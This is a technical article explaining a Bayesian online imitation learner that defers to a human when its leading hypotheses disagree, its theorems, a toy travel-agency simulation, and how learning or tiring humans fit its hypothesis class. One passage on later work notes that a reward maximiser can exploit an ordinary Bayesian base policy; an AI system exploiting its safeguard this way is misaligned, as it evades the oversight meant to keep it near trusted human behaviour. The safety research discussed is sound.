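# Modelling a changing human inside a Bayesian imitator's hypothesis class

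## How the Bayesian imitator works and what it guarantees

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the imitator, learns to act by copying a person who already knows how, called the demonstrator. The demonstrator might be a driver, a sales representative or a travel agent. The imitator records which actions the demonstrator picks in which circumstances, predicts what she would do next, and acts on the prediction in her place. The main difficulty is that the imitator's actions change the situations it faces next. A driving program that drifts a little to the left soon faces views of the road that the human driver never produced, and its training data contain little information about them.

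*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator whose training never ends. The imitator keeps a weighted list of hypotheses about how the human acts. It acts alone when the leading hypotheses agree and otherwise lets the human choose. The paper proves bounds on how often the imitator asks and on how far events can drift from what the human would have brought about. It also lets the human's behaviour depend on the whole past, so a hypothesis can in principle describe someone who learns on the job, tires in the afternoon or reacts to the imitator. How useful this is depends on the details of the algorithm and the size of the bounds.

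### Histories, policies and hypotheses

At each time step, either the human or the imitator picks an action from a finite set A, and the environment (everything outside them, such as the clients or the road) returns an observation. The record of a step holds the action, the observation and a bit q, which is 1 if the human picked the action and 0 if the imitator did. The history is the list of all records so far. The q bits alone form the query record, which shows when the imitator queried the human.

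A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given any history. It can be as simple as "send client 2 to a vegetarian restaurant two times in three", or it can depend on anything in the history, such as the number of complaints since Monday.

The hypothesis class is the finite or countable list of policies that the imitator considers possible for the human. Each policy has a prior weight, which is the probability the imitator gives it before seeing any data, and the weights sum to 1. The prior weight of the human's true policy is w.

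A countable list can cover a very wide range of policies. Cohen and colleagues give the example of all programs that compute a policy in linear time (time proportional to the length of the input), where each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight. They concede that the weights depend on the programming language, and that nobody has a clear criterion for choosing one.

### One step of the algorithm

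The imitator begins each step with a posterior weight for every hypothesis. This is the prior weight multiplied by the probabilities that the hypothesis gave to the actions the human chose, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1:

posterior weight of π ∝ w(π) × the product of π(action chosen | history at that step), over the steps with q = 1

The weights don't change at steps where the imitator acted alone, because the imitator's own choices are not evidence about the human.

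Next the imitator forms the top set by ranking the hypotheses by posterior weight and including each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The caution setting α is between 0 and 1. Suppose four hypotheses have weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. With α = 0.1, only the first two are included, because 0.07 is less than a tenth of 0.97. With α = 0.05 the third is also included, and with α = 0.01 all four are. The top set never has more than 1/α members, because the nth hypothesis can have at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

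For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any member of the top set assigns to it, and performs the action itself with exactly that probability. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the query probability, θ. With probability θ, the imitator asks the human to pick the action and updates the posterior weights.

An example with two hypotheses and two actions illustrates this. It is not from the paper, but its numbers follow from the paper's definitions.

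| | Action A | Action B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The imitator acts on its own with probability 0.9, taking A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.1, and asks the human with the remaining 0.1. Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal weight and the imitator asks. If the human picks A, the weights become about 0.53 and 0.47. If she picks B, they become about 0.33 and 0.67.

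Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and α is 0.1. Hypothesis 2 drops out of the top set once its weight falls below 0.1. This requires odds of 9 to 1 against it, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Each answer from the human supplies 0.037 nats on average, so the imitator needs about 60 answers, which takes about 600 steps at one question every ten steps. The top set then contains only hypothesis 1 and the minimum probabilities sum to 1, so the imitator permanently stops asking questions. With a more cautious α of 0.001, it needs about 190 answers.

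The imitator asks the human when its hypotheses assign different probabilities to what the human will do next. If one hypothesis gave A a probability of 1 and the other gave B a probability of 1, it would ask every time. Uncertainty about the human's next action does not by itself cause a question. If both hypotheses gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the imitator would pick one at random and never ask.

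### The five theorems

All the theorems assume realizability, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the human's true policy. Cohen and colleagues count this assumption and the need to choose α well among the main weaknesses of their results. They write that the assumption is infeasible in many realistic settings because a computational model of a person never matches the person exactly, and they leave the case of an approximate match to others. They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. Designers have to estimate w because they do not know the true policy.

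**Theorem 1 (limited querying).** With θₜ for the query probability at step t and |A| for the number of actions,

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over the infinite future, and the expectation is over everything that can happen when the imitator runs. Because the bound on the sum is finite, the query probability must tend to zero, but the questions may never end. For example, if the query probability shrinks like 1/√t, its cubes have a finite sum, but the imitator asks about 2√t questions by step t, and this number grows without limit. The theorem also implies that the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most t^(2/3) times the cube root of the right-hand side.

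The proof shows where the exponents come from. If the imitator saw a human choice at every step, the squared disagreement within the top set would have a finite sum. It sees one only with probability θ, and this extra factor turns the square into a cube. A member of the top set may hold as little as a share α of the weight at or above its rank, so an error bound on the weighted average of the leading hypotheses loosens by a factor of α⁻² when applied to a single member. Up to 1/α members each need such a bound, which brings the total factor to α⁻³. The authors call their proof fairly circuitous and do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

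The bound is loose by the standards of Bayesian prediction. In the forum discussion *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, michaelcohen (2021) noted that the error of a full Bayesian average grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, while the error of a method that follows the single leading hypothesis grows with 1/w itself. He added that his own bound is worse than that. Since α must be less than w, the right-hand side effectively grows like the fourth power of 1/w.

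**Theorem 2 (the top set contains the truth).**

P( the true policy is in the top set at every step ) ≥ 1 − α/w

The reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next, whatever the human does and whenever the imitator asks. This makes it a non-negative supermartingale, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. As long as it stays below 1/α, the true policy has a weight above α and belongs to the top set, however the rest of the weight is spread.

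In the two-hypothesis example w is 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the true hypothesis has a chance of up to 0.2 of dropping out at some point. In this example it could then never return, because the imitator would have stopped asking. Lowering α to 0.001 reduces the chance to at most 0.002, but requires about 130 more answers.

**Theorem 3 (predictive convergence).** Write E for the event that the true policy stays in the top set throughout. If α < w, then

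E[ Σₜ ( Σₐ |imitator's probability of a − human's probability of a| )³ given E ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12) / (1 − α/w)

Here the imitator's probability of an action is the probability that it takes the action without asking the human. When the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action cannot exceed the action's true probability. The total gap between imitator and human is then exactly the missing probability, θ, which Theorem 1 already bounds. Cohen and colleagues point out that Theorems 1 to 3 are worth little individually, since an imitator that always asked would match the human perfectly. Together, the theorems show that the imitator comes to act like the human while asking less and less.

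The last two theorems concern how events unfold over time, and they require fairness, a condition that Theorems 1 to 3 do not need. Fairness means that neither the environment's observations nor the human's choices depend on the query record. A client who writes more curtly on learning that a machine chose his restaurant makes the environment unfair, and a demonstrator who grows careless after too many questions is an unfair human. The theorems need this condition because if identical actions have different effects depending on who picked them, no imitator can make events unfold as they would have under the human.

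**Theorem 4 (KL bound).** The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence a stretch of events gives, on average, for having come from one source and not another. For a fair human and environment, with α < w, compare the first t steps of actions and observations under the imitator with the same steps under the human, both given E:

KLₜ( imitator ‖ human ) ≤ t^(2/3) × α⁻¹ |A|^(1/3) (24/w + 12)^(1/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

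The total divergence may grow without limit, but more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step goes to zero. Because the imitator is the first argument, the divergence is large when the imitator does things the human would hardly ever do, but it can stay small when the imitator only leaves out some of what she would do.

**Theorem 5 (preserving unlikeliness).** Let B be some event within the first t steps, typically a bad one, and let p be its probability if the human acts the whole time. Write s for the right-hand side of Theorem 1, and z for (t² s / 27p)^(1/3). For a fair human and environment,

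P( B and E, under the imitator ) ≤ t² s / ( 27 (ln z − ln ln(1 + z))³ )

The bound shrinks to zero as p does, but only at the rate of a power of a logarithm. The proof relies on one inequality, which holds while the true policy is in the top set. The imitator's total probability for any action, counting the times it asks, is at most (1 + θ) times the human's. These factors multiply over t steps, and the individual factors approach 1 because θ tends to fall.

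In the two-hypothesis example with α = 0.1, s is 120,000. The inequality behind Theorem 5 then guarantees that an event's probability under the imitator stays below 1% over just 100 steps only if p, its probability under the human, is around e^(−4,900) or smaller. (This calculation is also not in the paper.) The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about everyday risks. It is most useful for things the human would never do, because when p is exactly zero, the imitator cannot cause the event while the true policy remains in the top set. Cohen and colleagues think these cases deserve the attention because the human may have an arbitrarily good reason for never causing an event, and a theory that caps how bad an outcome can be cannot account for that.

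### A simulated travel agency

The paper tests the algorithm on one toy problem. The demonstrator works for a high-end travel agency with three fussy clients. At each step, client 1 needs a restaurant for the night with probability 1/4, clients 2 and 3 with probability 1/16 each, and otherwise nobody does. She answers with four yes-or-no features: whether the restaurant has many vegetarian options, has a Michelin star, serves unfamiliar local specialities, and is Instagrammable. Going by intuition, she says yes to each feature for each client with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four features give twelve probabilities with three possible values each, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses.

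Each client also compares the recommendations he has received so far with what his own tastes would have produced, and he quits if some other set of probabilities explains them more than 100 times better. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single dinner without one.

Cohen and colleagues ran the simulation with α set to 10⁻¹⁴, using 20 random seeds and 32,768 (2¹⁵) steps per seed. No client ever quit, and the imitator asked an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run. That is 1.5% of all steps, or about 4% of the steps at which a client wanted something.

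At step 1,000 of one run, members of the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 for one combination of features for client 2, and the leading hypothesis gave 0.22. The imitator cautiously used the lowest value, 0.11, and added the difference to its probability of asking a question.

With equal prior weights, 17 possible actions and the same α, Theorem 1's upper bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but a sum of cubed probabilities over 32,768 steps can never exceed 32,768. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't explain the 487 questions. Theorem 2 is more useful, since it shows that the chance of the true hypothesis ever dropping out of the top set is at most about five in a billion.

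The simulation provides no evidence about people who change. The demonstrator's tastes stay fixed for the whole run, the list of hypotheses includes the true one by construction, and the clients' requests arrive at random regardless of what she recommends. The simulation does suggest that the algorithm can be far less demanding than its guarantees imply, in a favourable case.

### Later work on the same algorithm

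Later papers by the same authors reuse all or part of the imitator without changing the bound on questions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reinforcement learning, where a system maximizes a reward. A common safeguard penalizes the system for departing from a "base policy" that predicts what a trusted human would do. The paper shows that an ordinary Bayesian predictor makes a poor base policy, because in novel situations it must leave some probability on actions the human would never take, and a reward maximizer can exploit that. The minimum rule solves this problem while the true policy is in the top set, because a system that stays within a given KL distance of the cautious imitator then also stays within that distance of the human.

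The same paper calls the imitator intractable, reports no experiments with it, and describes a tractable approximation as an open question. It mentions a small collection of trained models as a possible stand-in for the top set, but expresses reluctance to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the hypotheses that matter.

Later work has drawn on Theorem 2 the most. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) look for plausible but cautious hypotheses as a possible guardrail for AI systems. An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, contains the same guarantee for theories of the world instead of policies. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the top set forever.

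*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a related agent that maximizes reward instead of imitating a human. Its prior allows for very large losses, so once it has learned to expect good rewards, it becomes averse to anything novel. It defers to a human or other trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor. This guarantee is about reward, and it still requires the true environment to be in the agent's hypothesis class. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) replies to informal arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten humanity's survival.

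### Why no stationarity assumption is needed

Before 2022, imitation learning theory assumed that training took place in episodes of some length T, with the environment reset after each one. Steps within an episode could depend on one another, but the episodes were independent draws from the same distribution, which ordinary statistical learning handles well. In a survey of this work, Cohen and colleagues describe a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who showed that a classifier with error rate ε on the situations the human meets can have an error of up to T²ε once the imitator acts for itself. A better training scheme reduces this to Tε if the imitator can approximately recover from mistakes. Other results in the survey need fewer labels or weaker assumptions about the demonstrator, but all of them require repeated access to identical copies of the environment.

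A driving program operates in such a world if it gets a new car after each crash, but not if it has only one car. The paper's other example is a sales representative who deals with potential clients by email. Nobody can reset a relationship with a client, and no simulation would anticipate what all the clients will want. A demonstrator who changes raises the same difficulty, though the paper does not put it this way. If she improves between the first episode and the hundredth, the episodes no longer come from one distribution, even if the environment resets perfectly.

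Restarts remain common in newer theory. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets an imitator stop its task when conditions have changed, but trains it on independent runs in a fixed environment. *Learning from First Discrepancies with Joint Reset and Pilot Guarantees* (2026) tests candidate policies on independent resets. One exception is *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026), whose learner, like the Bayesian imitator, does without restarts. It asks a mentor for help and transfers what it learns between similar states. This requires a notion of which states are similar, whereas the Bayesian imitator needs only its list of hypotheses.

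The list of hypotheses also removes the need to assume stationarity. In the usual theory, a learner averages over many visits to the same state, so it has to assume that the human behaves the same way on each visit. Cohen and colleagues treat the entire history as the state. The history grows with every step, so no state ever recurs, and there are no repeat visits to average over or across which behaviour could drift. Learning is still possible because each hypothesis fixes in advance a probability for every action after every history. A choice the human makes at step 40 is therefore evidence about a whole rule, including the probabilities it assigns to actions at step 4,000.

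The paper therefore doesn't assume that the environment or the demonstrator is stationary, and either may change qualitatively over time. It assumes realizability instead. A human who changes is covered if her way of changing, written as one policy over histories, is in the imitator's hypothesis class. The guarantees are weaker when the prior weight w on that policy is smaller.

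## Writing a learning, tiring or reactive human as a single policy

Whether a person's behaviour looks constant depends on which variables are used to describe it. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls a policy stationary if it depends only on the current state, and non-stationary if it also depends on time. A stationary policy can describe a racing driver who steers right whenever the car is about to leave the track on the left, but not a clerk who approves most refunds in spring and refuses most in autumn, because the reply to the same request depends on the season.

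Cohen and colleagues treat the whole history as the state, so a single policy can describe this clerk: approve most refunds up to a certain step, and refuse most of them afterwards. The policy stays the same throughout, and only the history she applies it to grows.

We can write any human's behaviour as a single policy, because her next reply always has some probability given everything that has happened so far. Writing it this way gives the imitator no information about her. Realizability still requires the hypothesis class to contain her particular policy, so it matters what such policies look like for the ordinary ways people change.

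### The clerk

Suppose a shop clerk approves or refuses customers' requests for refunds, exchanges and repairs. A fixed habit assigns a probability of approval to each of these three kinds of request. Each probability can take one of ten values (5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%), so there are 1,000 possible habits. She handles one request per step for 10,000 steps, which is about a year at 40 requests a day.

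The example is invented. Neither the clerk nor the formulas for her come from Cohen and colleagues, but they fit the paper's definitions. Write h for the history before her reply, t for the number of the step, x for the kind of request, and H(x) for the probability of approving it under habit H. A clerk who never changes then has the policy

π(approve | h) = H(x)

### A change of habit

A clerk who drops habit H₁ for habit H₂ at step s has the policy

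π(approve | h) = H₁(x) if t < s, and H₂(x) if t ≥ s

Each hypothesis includes the change time s, so a clerk who changes at step 4,000 and one who changes at step 4,001 are two different hypotheses, and the prior weight must be divided among all possible change times. Up to step 3,999, both behave exactly like a clerk who keeps habit H₁ for good, so a clerk's replies until then are no evidence about whether she will change.

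The trigger can also be an event. If she becomes strict after her manager's first complaint, H₂ applies from the first step at which the history contains a complaint. This hypothesis has no fixed change time, but it works only if the history includes complaints.

### Learning

Suppose that each kind of request has a correct reply under the shop's rules, and let N be the number of earlier requests of the same kind in the history. A simple learner is

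P(wrong reply | h) = 0.3 / (1 + N/20)

She gets 30% of requests wrong at first, 15% after 20 requests of that kind and 5% after 100.

This learner improves through exposure alone, whatever the results of her decisions. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) model the demonstrator more realistically, using two functions and a list of parameters that represents what she has learned so far. The function F turns the parameters into a policy, and the function L revises them after each demonstration. Her parameters after n demonstrations come from applying L n times to the starting values, so they depend only on those values and the record of demonstrations. Applying F to them therefore gives one fixed rule over histories. Giles and Chan note that this form technically allows any change of policy, though they consider only reasonable ways of learning.

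In their simulations, the parameters are estimates of how good each action is in each situation, and L is

new estimate = N/(N+1) × old estimate + 1/(N+1) × latest result

Here N is the number of times she has tried that action in that situation. The estimate is a running average, so each new result changes it less as N grows. She picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × estimate), where a larger β makes her more likely to pick the action with the highest estimate.

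A rule of this kind needs a record of the clerk's results, such as which of her decisions the manager overturned. Some results are private, such as how much a listener enjoyed a song. Giles and Chan's observer sees the demonstrator's situations and actions but not her rewards. For each hypothesis about her preferences, it fills in the rewards that a person with those preferences would have received and runs a separate simulated learner on them. The record can therefore omit anything that the hypothesis and the rest of the record together determine.

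In one of their examples, a demonstrator chooses between two actions. One usually yields an apple and the other a banana, but with some probability the outcomes swap. If that probability is one half, her choice doesn't affect which fruit she gets, so if she knows this, her choices reveal nothing about her taste. A learner who doesn't know it tends to repeat an action that gave her the fruit she likes and to abandon one that didn't. A learner who likes apples and one who likes bananas make their first choice with the same probabilities, so their tastes show only in how they respond to the history.

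### Tiring

Let b be the number of hours since the clerk's last break. A simple rule for tiredness is

P(wrong reply | h) = 0.02 + 0.01 × b

Her error rate is 2% right after a break and 8% six hours later. Because b is measured in hours, not steps, the record must contain the time of each request and each break.

Real tiredness can shift a person's decisions in one direction instead of simply adding mistakes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that readers of screening images call back 5% of women for further tests at the start of a working day and 3.5% by the 200th case. Counting from any break of 20 minutes or more, the rate starts at 4.7% and falls to 3.2%. Over the first 200 cases of the day, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly do not call back rises from 95.3% to 96.5%. The readers become less inclined to call anyone back as the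 day goes on, so a faithful rule would make that inclination depend on the number of cases since the last break and on the length of the break.

In other tasks, breaks seem to do little. In *Face matching in a long task*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They started at just over 80% correct, but their accuracy on pairs showing different people fell close to 50%, and enforced five-minute rests made no detectable difference. Total time on the task would be the better input to a policy that models them. *The impact of rest breaks on subjective fatigue in physicians* suggests a mixture of effects. Doctors reported less fatigue in the half hour after a break, but the benefit had gone after 60 to 90 minutes, and fatigue rose with the hour of the day regardless of breaks.

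A designer who is unsure which of these forms fits can put several on the list, but each needs its own data. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes a risk index for shift work based on the type and length of the shift, the number of consecutive shifts, the minutes since the last break and the length of breaks. A history can include all of this if somebody logs it, but the history in Cohen and colleagues' travel agency lists only clients and recommendations.

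### Answering a partner

Models of people who work with robots supply rules for reactive humans. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can rotate it clockwise or anticlockwise. If the robot turns the other way from her, she switches to its direction at the next step with a fixed probability p, which the paper calls her adaptability, and otherwise insists on her own:

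P(she turns the robot's way | h) = 1 if their last directions agreed, and p if they differed

This version needs only the last step of the history. In a more general version, the human works out what the robot is doing from the last k steps. The memory is short because people in a fast task have neither the time nor the capacity to weigh the whole history. Adaptability differs between people but stays constant during the task, so a hypothesis class can cover it with one hypothesis for each value of p.

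In an online experiment, 60% of participants adapted to a robot that insisted silently, while all participants adapted when the robot could also give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". A record of movements alone would leave out the commands that caused this difference.

Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, first assume that people respond to the entire history of an interaction, then simplify this to the last k steps plus a hidden intention, which for a driver is to be aggressive or conservative. Ten people drove in a simulator, eight times in each manner, and the error in predicting them stopped falling once k reached 2. Two steps may well be enough for a driver who is letting another car into her lane, but not for the learning clerk, because a rule based on only the last two steps cannot depend on how many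 refunds she has handled.

### What the record must contain

The changes differ in what they depend on, and this decides whether a function of the history can express them.

| The change depends on | Function of the history? | The record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | Yes | The number of steps, or time stamps if hours matter |
| Past actions and observations | Yes | Whatever she responds to, such as complaints, breaks or a partner's moves |
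| The query record | Yes | Who chose each action |
| A hidden state | Only as an average over its possible values | Signs of the state, such as her own earlier replies |
| The imitator's predictions | In principle | The predictions she saw, or everything needed to recompute them |

A person's past choices alone are rarely enough to predict her next ones. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and then tested them on transcripts with parts removed. They scored predictions on a scale where 1 is performance with the full transcript and 0 is guessing. Without the instructions, the models scored 0.84. When generic placeholders replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got, the score fell to −0.12, and with only past choices, it fell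 to −0.26. Some of the drop below zero may come from giving the models transcripts unlike those in their training. Still, a log of a clerk's decisions without the requests and their results looks like a poor basis for predicting her.

The history already includes the query record, so a single policy can represent even an unfair clerk. The algorithm also computes the imitator's predictions from the history, but a hypothesis that recomputes them must contain a working copy of the imitator, which itself uses the list of hypotheses.

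Private influences, such as a bad night's sleep, upsetting news or the start of a cold, affect the clerk's replies without appearing in the history. If an influence occurs independently at each step, a policy can average over it. Suppose she is distracted at 10% of steps, and gets 50% of her replies wrong when distracted and 5% otherwise. Her overall error rate is 9.5%. A policy that assigns a 9.5% chance of error at every step describes her exactly, because knowing about past distractions would not improve the next prediction.

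Now suppose that the distraction lasts all day, on one day in ten. The average is still 9.5%, but her mistakes now come in clusters. If she gets the first two requests of the morning wrong, the probability that this is a bad day rises to 92%, and the probability of a mistake on the third request is 46%. (These figures are for illustration and follow from Bayes' rule.) The day's condition is a hidden state. Writing z for its possible values, the policy over histories is

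π(approve | h) = Σ_z P(z | h) × H_z(x)

where H_z is her habit in condition z. The weights P(z | h) come from the replies she has given, so they also depend on when the imitator asked her.

Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, give a general model of hidden states. The state is drawn from a starting distribution, then changes with probabilities that depend on its current value, the situation and the team's actions, including the partner's. In their example, two teammates carry boxes too heavy for one person, and each teammate's hidden state is the box they intend to carry next. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a person whose hidden view of the task changes with the robot's actions. The robot may even fail on purpose to teach the person something.

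### Which human the imitator copies

If the true rule is in the hypothesis class, a successful imitator reproduces the way the human changes over time. It improves as a learner would have improved, and late in the day it makes the mistakes a tired clerk would have made.

Under Theorem 3, the imitator has to match the clerk's error rate as it rises, because the theorem measures the distance to the human's actual probabilities, mistakes included. An imitator that still acted at the clerk's 2% error rate six hours after a break would be off by 0.06 on each of the two replies, or 0.12 in total. Over infinitely many afternoons, the sum of the cubes of these gaps would grow without limit, which the theorem rules out as long as the true policy stays in the top set.

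This can make the service worse as the imitator learns. Suppose the top set contains two hypotheses, the true one and a tireless clerk. Six hours after the break, the error rate is 8% under the true hypothesis and 2% under the tireless clerk. By the minimum rule, the imitator gives the wrong reply with probability 0.02, gives the right one with probability 0.92, and asks the human with probability 0.06. The tired human gets 8% of those questions wrong, so the customer gets a wrong reply about 2.5% of the time overall. Once the imitator has ruled out the tireless clerk, that rate rises to 8%.

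There is some evidence that one fixed program can copy a changing learner in practice. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trained a network to predict the actions in the complete training histories of other learning programs. The network then improved at tasks by itself while its parameters stayed fixed. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) explains that this happens because a model has to approximate how the learner improves at each step to predict the next action in its history. In the 2022 experiments, the network needed less data than the original programs, which is useful in engineering, but a strict imitator should have learned just as slowly as they did.

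The best evidence about people comes from *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101, a dataset of human choices in psychology experiments, and then let the model continue experiments from its own responses. When choosing between two options with unknown payoffs, the model did about as well as people and explored in a similar way. In a task that separates two styles of learning, its runs covered the range of styles that people show, not just the average. Psych-101 has about 178 choices per participant, so these results concern learning within a session and are little evidence of how a clerk changes over a year.

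A designer may not want the imitator to copy every change the human goes through. The designer could copy her as she was at the start, by recording her for a few weeks, fitting a fixed habit to the recordings and not updating it afterwards. Another option is to keep the full rule but give it an edited history in which she has always just returned from a break. None of the five theorems covers the edited version, and the imitator's questions would still go to the real human, tired or not. Cohen and colleagues want events to unfold as though the demonstrator had been acting the whole time, so their imitator has to copy the human including the ways she would have changed by then.

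Neither the earlier nor the later version of the human is the right one to imitate for every kind of change. Most employers would want the later version of a learner and the earlier version of a tired worker. If the clerk becomes stricter because the shop has new rules, the later version is right, but if she starts approving everything to avoid arguments, the earlier one is probably right. The imitator can't tell these cases apart because it measures only how closely it resembles the human, not how good the behaviour is. Ordinary imitation learning has the same limitation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that also writes the policy to be copied as a function of the history, warns that demonstrations may contain errors and varying operator styles.

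People often settle the question by deciding when to record. Giles and Chan mention the common habit of letting demonstrators practise before data collection, which makes the practised human the target. Their own method instead tries to infer what the demonstrator wants. A machine could then pursue that without repeating her beginner's mistakes, provided the assumptions about how she learns are good enough.

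The imitator's presence also changes which human there is to copy. Suppose the clerk learns only from requests she handles herself, and the imitator has passed her 300 of the 3,000 refunds so far. With N counting only her own cases, the learning formula gives her an error rate of 1.9% on refunds, compared with 0.2% if she had handled them all. The imitator never observes that more practised clerk, and by Theorem 3 it gets closer to the one who makes 1.9% errors. Tiredness may have the opposite effect, since a clerk with fewer requests to answer gets more rest. Theorem 4 doesn't apply to either clerk, because neither is fair.

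## What each possible change costs in prior weight

Because the prior weights sum to 1, every course of human change that a designer adds to the hypothesis class takes weight from the hypotheses already there, including the true one. The loss is easiest to track in nats, as the increase in ln(1/w) for a hypothesis with prior weight w. With equal weights, making the list of hypotheses a thousand times as long adds 6.9 nats for each hypothesis.

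### Counting the ways a clerk can change

The shop clerk has 1,000 possible habits and handles 10,000 requests in a year. (All her figures are again illustrative calculations.) If she never changes, equal weights give each habit a w of 10⁻³, or 6.9 nats. If she changes once at an unknown step, each hypothesis must specify her first and second habits and the change time. There are 1,000 × 1,000 × 9,999 such hypotheses, or about 10¹⁰, so equal weights give each a w of about 10⁻¹⁰, or 23.0 nats.

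With N habits, T steps and K changes, the count is

number of hypotheses = N^(K+1) × C(T − 1, K)

where C(T − 1, K) is the number of ways to choose K change times from the steps after the first.

| Changes in the year | Hypotheses | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10³ | 6.9 nats |
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 23.0 nats |
| 2 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 38.5 nats |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁶⁶ | 153.0 nats |

The first change adds 16.1 nats and an eleventh would add 13.7. Later changes add slightly less because the order in which one lists the change times doesn't matter.

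A designer rarely knows how many changes to expect. It is better to give half the total weight to the hypotheses with no change, a quarter to those with one, an eighth to those with two, and so on, and to divide each share equally among its hypotheses. The negative log prior is then 7.6 nats for a clerk who never changes and 160.6 nats for one who changes ten times. If every hypothesis with up to ten changes had equal weight, even the clerk who never changes would have a negative log prior of 153 nats, because the ten-change hypotheses vastly outnumber the rest. A class can thus allow for many changes while taking almost no prior weight from the hypotheses in which a person stays the same.

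The prior penalty is also smaller if the designer knows something about how the clerk changes. If new habits begin only at the start of a working day, there are 249 possible change times instead of 9,999, which reduces the penalty by 3.7 nats per change. A change set off by the first complaint needs no specified time, so its penalty is 13.8 nats, or 16.8 if the designer lists twenty possible triggers. For a clerk who alternates ten times between the same two habits, the penalty is 90.8 nats instead of 153, since each habit has to be specified only once. All these reductions depend on the designer being right. If the class allows habits to change only at the start of a working day, it excludes a clerk who changes hers at lunch.

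### What a mixture pays when it sees every step

For ordinary Bayesian prediction, these costs are small. A Bayes mixture predicts with the average of all the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior weight. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reviews the standard result for a mixture that observes every step. If the true rule has prior weight w, then

total expected error over all steps, in KL divergence ≤ ln(1/w)

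The probability that the mixture gives to any sequence of events is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses, to which the true hypothesis contributes w times the true probability. The true probability is therefore at most 1/w times the mixture's, and the logarithm of their ratio is at most ln(1/w). The expected value of this logarithm equals the sum of the expected KL errors at the individual steps, so that sum is also at most ln(1/w).

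The argument does not require the true rule to be stationary, and the limit does not grow with the number of steps. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) state a counterpart for N forecasters, in which the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most ln N, however long the sequence. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Hutter's bound applies to an average over possible sequences, but large overshoots are rare. With error measured by the squared Hellinger distance, a relative of KL divergence, the probability that the total exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c is at most about e^(−c/2), or 0.7% for c = 10.

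For the clerk with ten changes, the bound is 153 nats for the year, or 0.015 per request. Whether modelling the changes is worth that many nats depends on how much she changes. Suppose her approval rate for refunds drops from 85% to 25%. A predictor that keeps using the old rate loses 0.90 nats per refund on average, so modelling the change makes up for the 16.1 nats it adds within about 18 refunds. If the rate drops only to 75%, the average loss is 0.034 nats per refund, and making up the 16.1 nats takes nearly 480 refunds.

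Modelling change therefore carries a small penalty for a mixture that is updated on all the data, but a larger one under the imitator's bounds on the number of questions, which grow with a power of 1/w.

### Smooth curves

An abrupt change is expensive because its timing and the new habit are both arbitrary. A gradual change that follows a formula has only the parameters of the formula to specify. For a family of rules with d continuous parameters, Hutter gives a bound on the mixture's total expected error after T steps that has the form

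(d/2) ln T + a constant

under some regularity conditions. The constant depends on the prior density at the true parameters and on how strongly the predictions react to them. The first term arises because T observations typically fix a parameter only to within about 1/√T. Only about √T values of each parameter are then distinguishable, and picking one of them costs ½ ln T.

The two parameters of the learning clerk's error curve, 0.3/(1 + N/20), are her initial error rate of 0.3 and the 20 that sets how fast she learns. Over 10,000 steps, they reduce her model's log prior weight by 9.2 nats plus the constant. Her error rate changes with every request she handles, but this reduction may well be smaller than the one for a clerk who changes abruptly once.

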